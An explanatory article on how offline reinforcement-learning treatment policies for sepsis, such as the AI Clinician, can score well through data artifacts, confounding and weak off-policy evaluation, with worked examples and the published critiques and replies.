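# Shortcut behaviours in reinforcement-learning policies for sepsis, ventilation and sedation

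## How a treatment policy is learned from intensive-care records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm searches for the rule that collects the most reward over a sequence of decisions. The reward is a number that the designers choose. A game-playing program can find such a rule by playing millions of games, but researchers can't experiment on critically ill patients that way. Since about 2017 they have turned to offline reinforcement learning, which computes a policy from the records of patients whom doctors have already treated. A policy is a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment. Much of this work concerns sepsis, and some concerns mechanical ventilation and sedation. Several of the resulting policies scored well for reasons that had little to do with patients getting better. The steps in building one policy show how this can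 happen.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by an infection. Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Blood pressure can fall so far that the organs receive too little blood. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids, usually a salt solution, and with vasopressors such as noradrenaline, which raise the pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much of either is harmful, and evidence on how to balance them is limited. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then vasopressors if the pressure stays low. The suggested initial target is a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of 65 mm Hg. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence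 as low for the fluid volume, very low for the order of treatments and moderate for the pressure target. For patients who still have poor circulation after the first fluids, it accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach. A method that could learn better doses from past cases would therefore be useful.

### Building the AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They built it from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. They used four fifths of those admissions to compute policies and the remaining fifth to choose among them. They ran the final test on eRI, a separate database from Philips, with 79,073 sepsis admissions in 128 American intensive-care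 units.

The team first estimated when each patient's sepsis began, using the time of the first antibiotic or the first sample sent for culture. They took the data from up to 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after and divided them into 4-hour windows. They averaged readings such as heart rate and summed quantities such as urine output, which left 48 numbers per window. They filled in missing measurements by carrying the last value forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps using data from similar patients.

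An algorithm called k-means then defined the patient states by sorting all the windows into 750 clusters. It repeatedly assigned each window to the nearest cluster centre and moved each centre to the average of its members. Each patient's state at any moment was recorded only as a cluster number. This drastic compression treats two patients in the same cluster as interchangeable, whatever happened to them earlier. The clustering also gives every variable the same weight in measuring similarity, although Komorowski (2019) concedes in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis*, that a clinician would rate blood pressure as a better sign of how sick someone is than magnesium.

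The actions were 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. Level 1 meant no drug, and the other four levels were quartiles of the doses that doctors had actually given. The thesis lists the cut-offs, with the median dose of each level in brackets:

| Level | Fluid over 4 hours, mL | Share of windows | Highest vasopressor dose, µg/kg/min | Share of windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
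| 1 | 0 | 23% | 0 | 83% |
| 2 | up to 50 (30) | 19% | up to 0.08 (0.04) | 4% |
| 3 | 50–180 (85) | 20% | 0.08–0.22 (0.13) | 4% |
| 4 | 180–530 (320) | 19% | 0.22–0.45 (0.27) | 4% |
| 5 | over 530 (946) | 19% | over 0.45 (0.68) | 5% |

The policy recommends the median dose of whichever level it selects, so it can never recommend more than 0.68 µg/kg/min of vasopressor. Five in six windows involve no vasopressor, so the database contains much less data on how patients respond to these drugs than its size suggests.

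The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. It was given at the end of the recorded stay, and the reward at every earlier step was zero. One stay from the thesis shows what the algorithm received. A patient in state 116 gets a little fluid. In the next window, the patient is still in state 116 and gets a little fluid and a medium dose of vasopressor. The patient then gets a moderate volume of fluid and no vasopressor for two windows, in states 709 and 313, and neither treatment in the following window, in state 191. The patient dies, and the sequence ends with −100.

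In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues give three reasons for judging treatment by survival, even though blood pressure responds within minutes: nobody knows the right pressure for an individual patient, treatments that improve short-term readings have sometimes worsened survival, and survival is what matters to patients. However, survival provides a weak learning signal, because a single number at the end is used to evaluate every dose.

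With states, actions and rewards in place, the team could count. For each state $s$ and dose combination $a$, they tallied how often patients moved on to each possible next state $s'$, and turned the tallies into proportions:

$$T(s',s,a)=\frac{\text{times } a \text{ in state } s \text{ led to } s'}{\text{times } a \text{ occurred in state } s}$$

Death and discharge are two extra states that no patient leaves. By Komorowski's count, 72.5% of the table's 18,800 pairings of a state with a dose combination never occur in the training data. He also removed pairings seen five times or fewer, which left 80% of the table empty and about five permitted dose combinations per state.

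The last step, policy iteration, involves no patients at all. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy $\pi$ and computes the value of each state, meaning the reward to expect from there onwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s',s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr]$$

Here $R(s')$ is the reward on reaching the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, set to 0.99, that makes later rewards count for slightly less. The algorithm then switches each state to the dose combination with the highest expected reward, recomputes the values and repeats until nothing changes. As an invented example, suppose all patients who received dose A in some state went straight to an outcome, and 60% survived. Dose A then has a value of 60 − 40 = 20. If 70% survived after dose B, B has a value of 40, and the policy for that state becomes B. In most real cases the next state is another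 illness state whose value depends on later doses, so the calculation has to be repeated several times. The finished policy is a list of 750 entries, one dose combination per cluster. A new patient is matched to the nearest cluster centre and assigned the dose combination listed for it.

Because k-means starts from partly random positions, each run yields different clusters and so a different policy. The team built 500 versions and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. On the eRI patients, the chosen policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients in eRI received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended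 ones. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of the policy's treatments was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians", but said the policy would need prospective trials.

The university's publicity went further, claiming in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* (Wighton) that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. The nearest figure in the thesis, 96.1%, is not a share of decisions but the share of 2,000 random resamplings of the eRI patients in which the policy's estimated value was at least as high as the clinicians'. After critics questioned which patients the evaluation really counted, its developers described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready as a medical device". *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), a study of how 24 intensive-care clinicians used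 the system's recommendations, noted that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively in a clinical setting.

Later studies still reuse parts of the AI Clinician's method. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) uses the same 4-hour windows and the same grid of 25 doses. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) follows the AI Clinician's data pipeline but replaces the grid with continuous doses. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses ICU-Sepsis, a ready-made table of 716 states and 25 actions that other researchers derived from MIMIC-III. A flaw in how the original states or doses were defined can therefore affect later work, even by researchers who never used the original code.

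### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

The 84.5 needs explaining, since no patient was ever treated under the policy. Researchers call the task off-policy evaluation: estimating how a new policy would have performed from patients who were treated under another one. The usual tool is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment matched the new policy. For a stay of $T$ time steps the weight is

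$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient actually got at step $t$, and $\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that clinicians would choose it in that state. The estimated value of the new policy is the average, over all patients, of the weight times the reward. The logic is that of a survey that reached too few young people and counts each one double. If clinicians give the recommended dose half the time, a patient who got it also has to stand in for one who didn't.

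Suppose the new policy always recommends one particular dose, and clinicians choose it 40% of the time at each of 13 steps. Because a stay's weight is a product over its steps, a single mismatch makes the weight zero. If those choices are independent, the chance that a stay matches throughout is $0.4^{13}$, or about one in 150,000. MIMIC-III and eRI together supplied the AI Clinician with 96,156 admissions, so on these assumptions one would expect fewer than one full match. Real agreement isn't constant, and short stays match far more easily than long ones. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, computed a sepsis policy by a similar method and found that on average only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight. Those 25 had stays of 3.7 windows on average, compared with 13 in the full data.

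To avoid zero weights, Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy when scoring it, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and the other 24 actions shared the remaining 1%. Every stay then keeps some weight, but if the 1% is spread evenly, a single mismatch makes a stay count about 2,400 times less than a match would, other things being equal. They also used the weighted form of the estimator, which divides by the average weight to keep a few enormous weights from pushing the estimate outside the possible range. Without that correction, the thesis reports a median value of 2.3 trillion for a quantity that cannot exceed 100. The correction introduces some bias, and it can't make up for a lack of patients whose treatment matched the policy. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a sepsis project, still reports the weighted estimate to allow comparison with earlier work, but warns that it varies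 widely when the learned policy departs far from what doctors did.

A policy value is hard to judge until one converts it into deaths. With +100 for survival, −100 for death, a mortality rate $m$ and stays of about $T$ steps, Gottesman and colleagues use the approximation

$$V\approx\gamma^{T}\bigl[100(1-m)-100m\bigr]=100\,\gamma^{T}(1-2m)$$

With their discount factor of 0.95, 13 steps and 21% mortality, $0.95^{13}$ is about 0.51 and $1-2m$ is 0.58, which gives a value of about 30, in agreement with their estimate for the physicians. If nobody died, the value would be only about 51. One of their model-based calculations produced an estimate of 70, which is impossible for 13-step stays because it would require both no deaths and much shorter stays. Because of discounting, a policy can also gain value without saving anyone, if survivors in the table reach discharge sooner.

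The AI Clinician used a discount factor of 0.99, so its values are on a different scale from those of Gottesman and colleagues and can't be compared with them directly. Komorowski converted between value and mortality for his own policy, using 14 steps. The clinicians' mortality of 18.9% in MIMIC-III corresponds to a value of 54. The policy's value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of 1.5%, which he called clearly an overestimate of what anyone could achieve. He also simulated patients from the transition table. Mortality under the clinicians' policy was 22.47%, almost exactly the true figure of 22.5%, but mortality under the learned policy was 0.014%, an absurd estimate for treatment that doctors hadn't given.

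### Three sources of shortcuts

Shortcut behaviour here means a learned treatment pattern that raises the training reward or the estimated value without a matching benefit to patients. It can arise in three ways, each of which needs a different fix.

One problem is a reward that omits something important. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) give the example of rewarding only blood-pressure targets, which could lead to excessive vasopressor doses and long-term harm. The AI Clinician's reward is much less open to this criticism, but it gives the same +100 for a full recovery as for survival with lasting disability, and sepsis leaves many survivors with physical or cognitive problems.

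A policy can also learn from a confounded estimate of what treatment does. Sicker patients get more drugs and die more often, so unless the states capture severity well, the drugs look deadly. One version of this problem arises because doctors who judge a case hopeless may stop the vasopressors, and the patient dies soon afterwards. To guard against it, Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the data and died within the next 24 hours. That rule works because such cases can be recognised in the records, but a doctor's bedside impression that a patient is deteriorating often leaves no trace there.

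The remaining source is an artifact of recording or processing. The AI Clinician's data stop 48 hours after the estimated onset of sepsis, but the reward depends on survival at 90 days. Komorowski found a patient who was still on vasopressors and large volumes of fluid when the data ended, but who survived. In the transition table, that patient goes from severe illness to discharge in a single step, and the last dose is credited with the full +100 reward. The jump results from where the team cut the record, not from the patient's physiology.

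These faults are independent, so a perfect model of what each dose does would not make a badly chosen reward less harmful, nor would a perfect reward correct a confounded table. Some cases are harder to assign to a single fault. When Gottesman and colleagues let an algorithm decide only when to intubate patients, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, but the excess disappeared once it could also recommend fluids and vasopressors. They attribute the excess to the algorithm identifying patients who needed more care when intubation was the only care it could recommend. This is probably closest to confounding, since the other treatments still affected the outcomes, but one could equally blame the limited list of actions.

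The AI Clinician never acted on a patient or received a reward for a dose of its own. Its policy came from policy iteration, which solved a set of equations whose coefficients came from other people's decisions. People often describe such results as an algorithm "gaming" its reward, but the word fits a program that acts and drifts towards whatever earns the most reward, like a game-playing agent that circles a bonus item instead of finishing the race. Both kinds of algorithm pick the option with the highest estimated value. When the estimates are uncertain, the one picked tends to be too high, and the algorithm cannot distinguish a dose that works from a dose that looks good because of an error in the table. A game-playing agent that overrates a move can correct its estimate after losing, whereas an offline policy gets no such feedback from patients and stays wrong until somebody examines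 it.

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could contribute to harm, ideally done before the system is used. Analysts start from the harm and work back to the circumstances that could produce it. For example, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a study of the AI Clinician, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis resuscitation and then identified unsafe scenarios.

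## Withholding treatment from the sickest patients

As a septic patient's organs fail, doctors usually give more fluid and more vasopressor. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that the policies they computed from MIMIC-III instead tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. The SOFA score adds up points for failure in six organ systems, to a maximum of 24, so a very high score means that several organs are failing at once.

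Raghu and colleagues had a similar problem in 2017, when their sepsis policy recommended lower doses of both drugs for severely ill patients. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021), Raghu's team attributed this to the small number of severe cases in the data. Gottesman and colleagues offered a more specific explanation. Most patients with high severity scores received aggressive treatment, and many of them died anyway. Hardly any went untreated, so the algorithm had almost no data on how badly that would have turned out.

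Gaps in the data can make withholding treatment look attractive because many methods fill them with guesses. A neural network that estimates the value of every dose for every patient has to extrapolate from the cases it was fitted to, and the untreated patients among them are mostly the milder ones, who survive. Riachi and colleagues cite experiments in which methods of this type overestimated the return from state-action combinations missing from the data. A search for the highest value tends to select these overestimates.

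Riachi and colleagues also point to the reward used by Raghu's team, which subtracted points for high SOFA scores, so even good treatment earned little reward while a patient was very ill. This may have made the policy more likely to withhold treatment, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gottesman and colleagues rewarded only survival and saw the same tendency.

Their brief report of it gives no SOFA cut-off, doses or count of affected patients, and it supports their explanation with reasoning rather than an experiment. The reasoning is easy to check with invented numbers, though.

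### How the totals mislead

The mistake can also occur when the data do contain untreated patients, if those patients differ from the treated ones. Suppose one state mixes two levels of severity, and 1,000 patients in it receive treatment while 20 do not:

| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 900 | 450 (50%) | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Less ill | 100 | 10 (10%) | 16 | 2 (12.5%) |
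| All | 1,000 | 460 (46%) | 20 | 5 (25%) |

Treatment lowers mortality among both very ill and less ill patients, yet overall mortality is higher among treated patients than untreated ones. Nine in ten treated patients were very ill, compared with one in five untreated patients, so the overall difference mostly reflects who received the drugs. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

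The algorithm works from the bottom row because the state number is its only description of a patient. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, and leaving out later decisions, treatment has a value of 54 − 46 = 8 and withholding it has a value of 75 − 25 = 50, so the policy for this state becomes "no treatment".

If doctors followed that policy, all 904 very ill patients and all 116 less ill patients in the state would go untreated. At the death rates in the table, about 692 of the 1,020 (68%) would die. Treating everyone would lower that to 45%. The algorithm's estimate of the death rate under its policy is 25%.

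A larger database wouldn't fix this. With a hundred times as many patients in the same proportions, mortality would still be 46% with treatment and 25% without, only with narrower error bars. Splitting the state by severity would fix it, because treatment would then score higher than withholding in both groups, by 0 to −50 among the very ill and 80 to 75 among the less ill. The AI Clinician's filter against rare treatments, which removed any state-treatment pairing seen five times or fewer, would help only after such a split. It would then remove withholding as an option for the very ill, since only four of them went untreated. In the mixed state, twenty patients went untreated, so withholding passes the filter.

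So it matters a lot whether the states separate patients by severity. The AI Clinician's clustering weighs all measurements equally, so two patients in the same cluster may not be equally close to death. To test how much the grouping matters, Gottesman and colleagues computed a sepsis policy with 100 clusters, then repeated the clustering from four other random starts. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. The recommended dose therefore depends heavily on which other patients happened to land in the same cluster, though this doesn't prove confounding.

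No statistical test can confirm that the data contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome, but some checks can reveal signs that they do not. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applies such a check to the standard sepsis dataset. It weights each patient by the inverse of the estimated probability of the treatment they received, then compares the average characteristics of groups that received different treatments. If the probabilities are right, the weighted groups should be similar. In the worked example they would differ, because an estimate based on the state number alone gives every treated patient the same weight, so the treated group stays 90% very ill and the untreated group 20%.

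Spear and colleagues concluded that the existing studies cannot be considered statistically robust. They leave open whether confounding or a poor model of the doctors' choices distorts the studies, or whether the check itself is too noisy for stays with many decisions. Noise is a real problem because the number of possible treatment sequences multiplies with every step, and few patients share any one of them. With all 25 dose combinations, the variances for different sequences had diverged by the fourth time step.

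### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Gottesman and colleagues described their own policies. The argument over whether the AI Clinician had the same fault began with Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, who tried to reproduce it. They had asked for the code in October 2018 and received a link to it only days before they posted their critique, so they worked from the published description. They also changed the design on purpose:

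| | AI Clinician | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from MIMIC-III | 17,083 | 5,366 |
| Who was included | Adults with sepsis | Sepsis patients who received both fluids and vasopressors |
| Time window | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Mortality | 22.5% | 40% |

Jeter and colleagues restricted the cohort to patients who had needed intervention, and shortened the time windows because vasopressors act almost at once. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, which they equate to about 30% mortality, compared with 40% mortality under the doctors.

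They then plotted one patient's blood pressure alongside the doses the doctors gave and the doses this policy recommended. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP) was below 65 mm Hg for much of the time, and the policy recommended no treatment.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues called the example "cherry-picked" and pointed out that it came from a different model, fitted to a small part of their data. They also considered it very unusual that the doctors had tolerated a MAP of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. They suggested that something outside the data probably explained this, and that the patient perhaps should have been excluded from the training set. A decision to limit care would be one possible explanation.

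This is largely right as a defence of the AI Clinician. A plot of one patient under another model can't show how often the original policy leaves low blood pressure untreated, and when safety engineers later counted such cases, the AI Clinician did better than the clinicians. But the plot does show that a policy can have a high estimated value and still leave a patient's low pressure untreated for hours.

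Jeter and colleagues partly blamed the reward, which omits blood pressure and so gives the algorithm no direct signal linking pressure to the need for drugs. Komorowski and colleagues defended survival as the goal and said trials were then testing blood pressure targets below 65 mmHg. This is a fair answer to a complaint about brief dips to 62 or 63, but a weaker one when a patient's pressure is 50.

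#### The zero-drug policy

For comparison, the original AI Clinician paper estimated the value of a policy that never gives either drug. Jeter and colleagues noticed that this "zero-drug" policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model, and took this as a sign that either the model or the evaluation was faulty. This result comes from the original study, not from their replication. Every patient in the replication had received both drugs, so no stay could have matched a zero-drug policy throughout.

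Gottesman and colleagues had already found the same result in their own data. With one form of weighted importance sampling, never treating anyone appeared to outperform every other policy they tried, including their learned one. When this no-treatment policy is evaluated, any patient who received even one dose of fluid or vasopressor has a weight of zero, so the estimate uses only patients who were well enough to need neither.

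Komorowski and colleagues gave this same explanation in reply. They wrote that the zero-drug score describes only the healthiest patients, so it can't be compared with the scores of the other two policies. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way. Its policy gives vasopressors to more patients than the doctors did, so its doses are further from the zero-drug policy than the doctors' doses are. They argued that if the results came from selecting healthy patients, the algorithm would mostly recommend no drugs.

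This rules out a policy that withholds treatment from everyone, but not one that withholds it only from the sickest patients, which is the behaviour Gottesman and colleagues described. A policy can raise average vasopressor use by giving small doses to many moderately ill people and still give too little to those in deep shock. According to the reply, most of the AI Clinician's recommended vasopressor doses are below 0.22 µg/kg/min, and the system suggests low doses for more patients. Settling whether it undertreats the sickest would require a breakdown of the recommendations by severity, which the reply doesn't give.

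#### Whether hard cases count

Jeter and colleagues' main argument is that a policy could score better than the doctors by disagreeing with them whenever the outlook is poor, regardless of whether its advice is any good. Some patients die despite the best available care, and their deaths lower the doctors' score. If the policy would have treated those patients differently, their stays carry almost no weight in its own score.

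They overstate how this happens by describing importance sampling as part of the training and suggesting that it favours stays with good outcomes. Policy iteration doesn't use the importance weights, and the formula for the weights doesn't include the outcome. The weights matter only when the team chooses among its 500 finished policies, and that choice will favour any that score well because they avoid the hard cases.

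Komorowski and colleagues replied that little can be inferred wherever the AI policy and the doctors differ, whichever is right, and that they saw no sign of the AI policy favouring the least sick patients. The limitation does apply both ways, since the method also ignores cases where the policy would have avoided a doctor's mistake. But it leaves no evidence either way about the hard cases, and a claim that the policy is reliably better than doctors needs that evidence.

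Importance sampling can in principle address Jeter and colleagues' objection by having the few very ill patients whose treatment matched the policy represent the rest. This works only if the states capture severity. In the worked example, 20 of 1,020 patients went untreated, so scoring the no-treatment policy counts each of them 51 times. Their 5 deaths become 255 out of 1,020, or 25%, the same wrong figure that produced the policy. Evaluation with the same states therefore repeats the error, even on new patients.

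Gottesman and colleagues also scored a policy that always takes the doctors' most common action in each state, which is as close to the doctors' practice as a fixed rule can get. Only 167 of 3,855 test patients received treatment that matched this policy throughout, and their stays averaged 6 windows, less than half the overall average. Long and complicated stays are therefore largely excluded from the calculation, even for a policy that hardly departs from normal practice.

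The two groups also disagreed about which patients belong in the data. Jeter and colleagues objected that nearly two thirds of the original patients never received a vasopressor, so the AI Clinician could earn credit by withholding treatment from people who didn't need it. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this objection treats the doctors' decisions as correct by definition. They wrote that deciding when to start a drug is among the hardest judgements in intensive care, and that little can be learned about it from a cohort in which everyone received both drugs. Both points seem sound. The broader cohort is the right one for learning when to start vasopressors, but in any overall average its many mild cases can hide poor advice for the severe ones.

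A check that the AI Clinician team had offered as reassurance would not have revealed selective withholding either, because it showed which patient variables influenced treatment but not whether they made treatment more or less likely. The team had fitted models that predict whether a patient gets a drug, then ranked the variables by their influence on the prediction. Jeter and colleagues imagined a policy that follows the doctors for most patients but withdraws treatment from anyone with many other illnesses. The ranking would put those illnesses near the top, as it would for a policy that gives such patients extra care. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the ranking was meant to identify the variables behind a decision, whether the decision was to give a drug or not.

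### Patients whose treatment doctors had stopped

Some of the sickest patients in the records went without treatment because their doctors and families had decided to stop it. In comfort care, the team aims to relieve symptoms and no longer tries to prolong life. It may turn off the vasopressors while the patient's blood pressure is still low and blood tests are getting worse. In the processed data, this looks like any other decision to give a dose of zero to a severely ill patient, who then died. None of the usual variables records that the goal of care had changed.

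Ren and Liao's *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* cites a review in which the share of intensive-care deaths involving withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84% across units.

The effect of these cases on a policy depends on how the algorithm uses them. An algorithm that imitates doctors may learn to reduce the dose as a patient gets sicker. One that maximises survival would instead learn from these cases to avoid withholding treatment, because a zero dose was followed by death. Gottesman and colleagues used an algorithm that maximised survival, so comfort care isn't a natural explanation for what they saw, and the worked example doesn't depend on comfort-care patients.

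The AI Clinician's exclusion rule for such cases is a guess based on doses and outcomes. *sepsis cohort*, a Python version of the selection code, labels its targets "possible withdrawals". It deletes a patient who meets all of these conditions:

- death within 90 days;
- no vasopressor in the last recorded window;
- an earlier vasopressor dose above 0.3 µg/kg/min;
- a final SOFA score at least half the patient's highest;
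- fewer than 20 windows of data.

A separate filter drops patients who died in intensive care or within 48 hours of leaving it, if the record ended less than 24 hours before death or discharge.

These rules will miss some withdrawals and remove some patients who were never on comfort care. The first rule misses patients whose dose peaked at 0.2, those whose vasopressor ran for part of the final window, and those whose doctors decided never to start the drug. A patient who came off vasopressors because the shock had resolved, still had some organ failure and died of another cause two months later would be wrongly removed.

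The first rule removes only patients who died, so a survivor with the same doses and SOFA scores stays in the data. If the three untreated, very ill patients who died in the worked example met the rule's conditions, deleting them would cut mortality in the untreated group from 25% to 12% and make withholding treatment look even better. There is good reason to exclude them if they really were on comfort care, but the remaining comparison would be even less informative about untreated severe illness.

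Researchers in other areas of medicine recognise this problem. *Association between blood culture positivity and in-hospital mortality in pediatric oncology patients*, a study of children with cancer and sepsis at a hospital in Guangzhou, had records of treatment withdrawal, so it didn't need to infer withdrawal from doses. Its main analysis excluded deaths after withdrawal, but the paper warned that this could introduce selection bias related to severity or prognosis.

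Sepsis researchers haven't handled these patients consistently. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), by Raghu and colleagues, lists exclusions for patients who received no intravenous fluid and those with too much missing data, but not for withdrawal of care. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) and *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both follow the AI Clinician's criteria and describe their cohorts as excluding admissions in which treatment was withdrawn. If they applied the rule above, that description is too strong, because the rule can only identify admissions that look like withdrawals.

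### An audit with altered lactate

Ren presented *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* in November 2026 at the annual symposium of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA). The paper looks for the effect of comfort care on the behaviour of two trained models. Ren and Liao call it "toxic mimicry" when a model copies a harmful pattern, such as stopping treatment, as though it were good care.

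The model that failed, MedDT, is a Decision Transformer, which treats a patient's stay as a sequence and predicts the next item in it. Its inputs are the patient's readings over up to six 4-hour windows, the doses already given and a figure for the reward still to come. Ren and Liao trained it to match the doctors' doses. The other model, HCT-RL, doesn't receive the earlier doses. Its training combines imitation with an estimate of long-term reward and a penalty for assigning high values to doses that the data don't support.

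For their main test, Ren and Liao varied lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. A level above 2 mmol/L, together with a need for vasopressors, is part of the definition of septic shock. In the test patients' records, they replaced lactate in every window with one fixed value and left all the other readings alone. They did this for 15 values, from two standard deviations below average to five above, and recorded how the recommended treatment changed.

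As lactate rose, the amount of treatment HCT-RL recommended increased steadily, to about 10% above the starting level. The amount MedDT recommended fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at extreme values. The rank correlation between lactate and recommended treatment was +1.00 for HCT-RL and −0.67 for MedDT.

Conventional scores did not reveal this problem. MedDT's mean squared error in predicting the doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, which is unsurprising because MedDT was built to copy doctors closely. MedDT also scored slightly higher on fitted Q-evaluation (65.3 to 63.4), an off-policy method that estimates a policy's value with a fitted model instead of reweighting patients. Anyone choosing between the two models on these scores would have picked the one that reduced treatment as lactate rose.

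The abstract describes the fall as a reduction in vasopressors, but the lactate test measured fluids and vasopressors together, as the length of a two-number dose vector. In a separate test of vasopressors alone, Ren and Liao lowered blood pressure step by step, first by itself and then while raising heart rate and lactate, as happens in worsening shock. On MIMIC-III, MedDT raised its vasopressor dose at nearly the same rate in both scenarios. On MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital, MedDT gave less vasopressor when the other signs of shock were present than when blood pressure fell alone, while HCT-RL gave more.

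It's less certain that comfort care is the reason. Ren and Liao had no labels for comfort-care patients, so they inferred the cause from the direction of the effect. If their data preparation, which follows the AI Clinician's, includes the exclusion rule, it had already removed the most recognisable cases of treatment withdrawal, and the pattern would have to come from cases the rule missed or from something else. The altered records could also cause odd behaviour, because a patient with extreme lactate for 24 hours but otherwise unchanged readings may resemble nobody in the training data.

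The comparison between the models doesn't isolate the cause either, because they differ in several ways. Ren and Liao attribute HCT-RL's better behaviour mainly to hiding the earlier doses and giving less weight to common actions. But in the imitation part of its training, they also weighted errors on active doses 21 times as heavily as errors on doses near zero. That alone might discourage a model from withholding treatment, whatever the reason for the zero doses. They trained each model from five random starting points but ran the lactate and blood-pressure tests on only one version of each, and they acknowledge that the results may vary between versions. A more direct test would be to identify comfort-care patients from the clinical notes, retrain MedDT without them and see whether the fall in treatment disappears.

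## High vasopressor doses learned from a handful of patients

A policy computed this way can also make the opposite mistake by recommending strong drugs for someone who is recovering without them. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III. They found 15 states in which doctors had chosen the recommended dose combination at most 1% of the time, then read the hospital notes of a patient who had passed through one of them.

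The patient had just had coronary bypass surgery. Her doctors started fluids and vasopressors about 8 hours into her stay in intensive care, and by hour 20 they had stopped or sharply reduced both. Radiology notes from around hour 12 record signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors later used diuretics to remove excess fluid. She went home five days after the operation. Her cluster at hour 20 had mostly normal readings and a mildly raised white-cell count. The most common treatment in that cluster was no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid over four hours, roughly enough to keep a drip line open. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and 0.13 µg/kg/min of vasopressor. Ji and colleagues thought this would probably have increased her risk of fluid overload.

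### Six survivors out of six

The state occurs 632 times in the training data. Doctors gave the usual treatment 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived. They gave the combination the policy recommends 6 times, and all 6 patients survived. If later decisions are ignored, the usual treatment has a value of about 84 and the recommended one 100. Six uses are just enough to pass the AI Clinician's filter against rare treatments, which counts uses regardless of how often the state occurred.

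Six survivors are very little evidence. If a treatment's true survival rate is $p$, the chance that six patients out of six survive is $p^6$. The lower end of the standard 95% confidence interval is the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

$$p=0.025^{1/6}\approx 0.54$$

Six survivors out of six is therefore compatible with a survival rate anywhere from 54% to 100% for the strong dose. The same method gives roughly 87% to 96% for the usual treatment, which lies entirely within that range. If the strong dose were exactly as good as usual care, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. If it cut survival to 80%, more than doubling the deaths, all six would still survive 26% of the time.

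Even this interval is too generous, because it applies to a dose chosen before seeing the results, and policy iteration chooses afterwards. Suppose a state has four rare doses, each given to six patients, and none is better or worse than usual care. The chance that at least one of them has a perfect record is 98%. If all four doses cut survival to 80%, the chance is still 70%. The algorithm then picks whichever dose has the perfect record, because the transition table stores only proportions and so doesn't distinguish 6 out of 6 from 600 out of 600. In the real table, a dose's value also depends on which state each patient moved to next, but those proportions come from the same six patients.

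The heart-surgery patient was not an isolated case. Ji and colleagues took the 100 states in which the recommended combination was rarest and compared it with the one doctors chose most often:

| In the 100 states | Recommended by the policy | Most common among doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of treatments | 1.5% | 35.7% |
| Average number of uses per state | 6.4 | 154.5 |
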